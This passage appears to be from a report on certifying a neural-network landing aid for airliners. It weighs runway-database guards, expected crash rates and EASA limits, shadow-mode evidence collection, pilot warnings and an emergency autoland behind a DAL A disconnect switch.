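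Redesign helps much more here than it does for the taxi, because runways do not move. A conventional guard can compare the network's estimate with satellite positioning and a runway database, and trigger a climb if they disagree. At 60 metres above the ground, a typical airliner is still about 16 seconds from touchdown. However, the guard cannot detect a vehicle on the runway, because the database does not include vehicles, and an error in the last few seconds may leave too little time to climb.

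Limiting the fleet does not make the remaining risk acceptable either. Ten aircraft that each land 2,000 times a year, with 10⁻⁵ fatal errors per landing, would have 0.2 crashes a year. With 150 people on board each aircraft, that is an average of 30 deaths a year. The hundred taxis would cause about 0.55 deaths a year, even on a very pessimistic assumption. The procedure therefore ends in refusal at the sixth step, and EASA's limit leads to the same result in Europe.

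The manufacturer can still collect evidence safely by running the network on ordinary flights without giving it any control of the aircraft. The radio beams show where the runway really was, so engineers can detect almost every error in position. A thousand aircraft would supply 2 million landings a year. But these landings would all be at well-equipped airports, and the network is meant for less well-equipped ones, where the lighting and markings may be worse.

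In the meantime, the network could warn pilots who are lining up with the wrong runway or a taxiway. After a false warning, they would climb away and try again. If the network failed to warn them, they would be no worse off than today, provided they had not come to rely on it. An emergency system that lands the aircraft when both pilots have collapsed is a harder case. Without it, everybody on board would probably die, so even a network that landed safely nine times in ten would have a strongly positive risk balance. The switch that keeps the network disconnected on every other flight would then need the high assurance instead, and engineers know how to build such a switch to DAL A.
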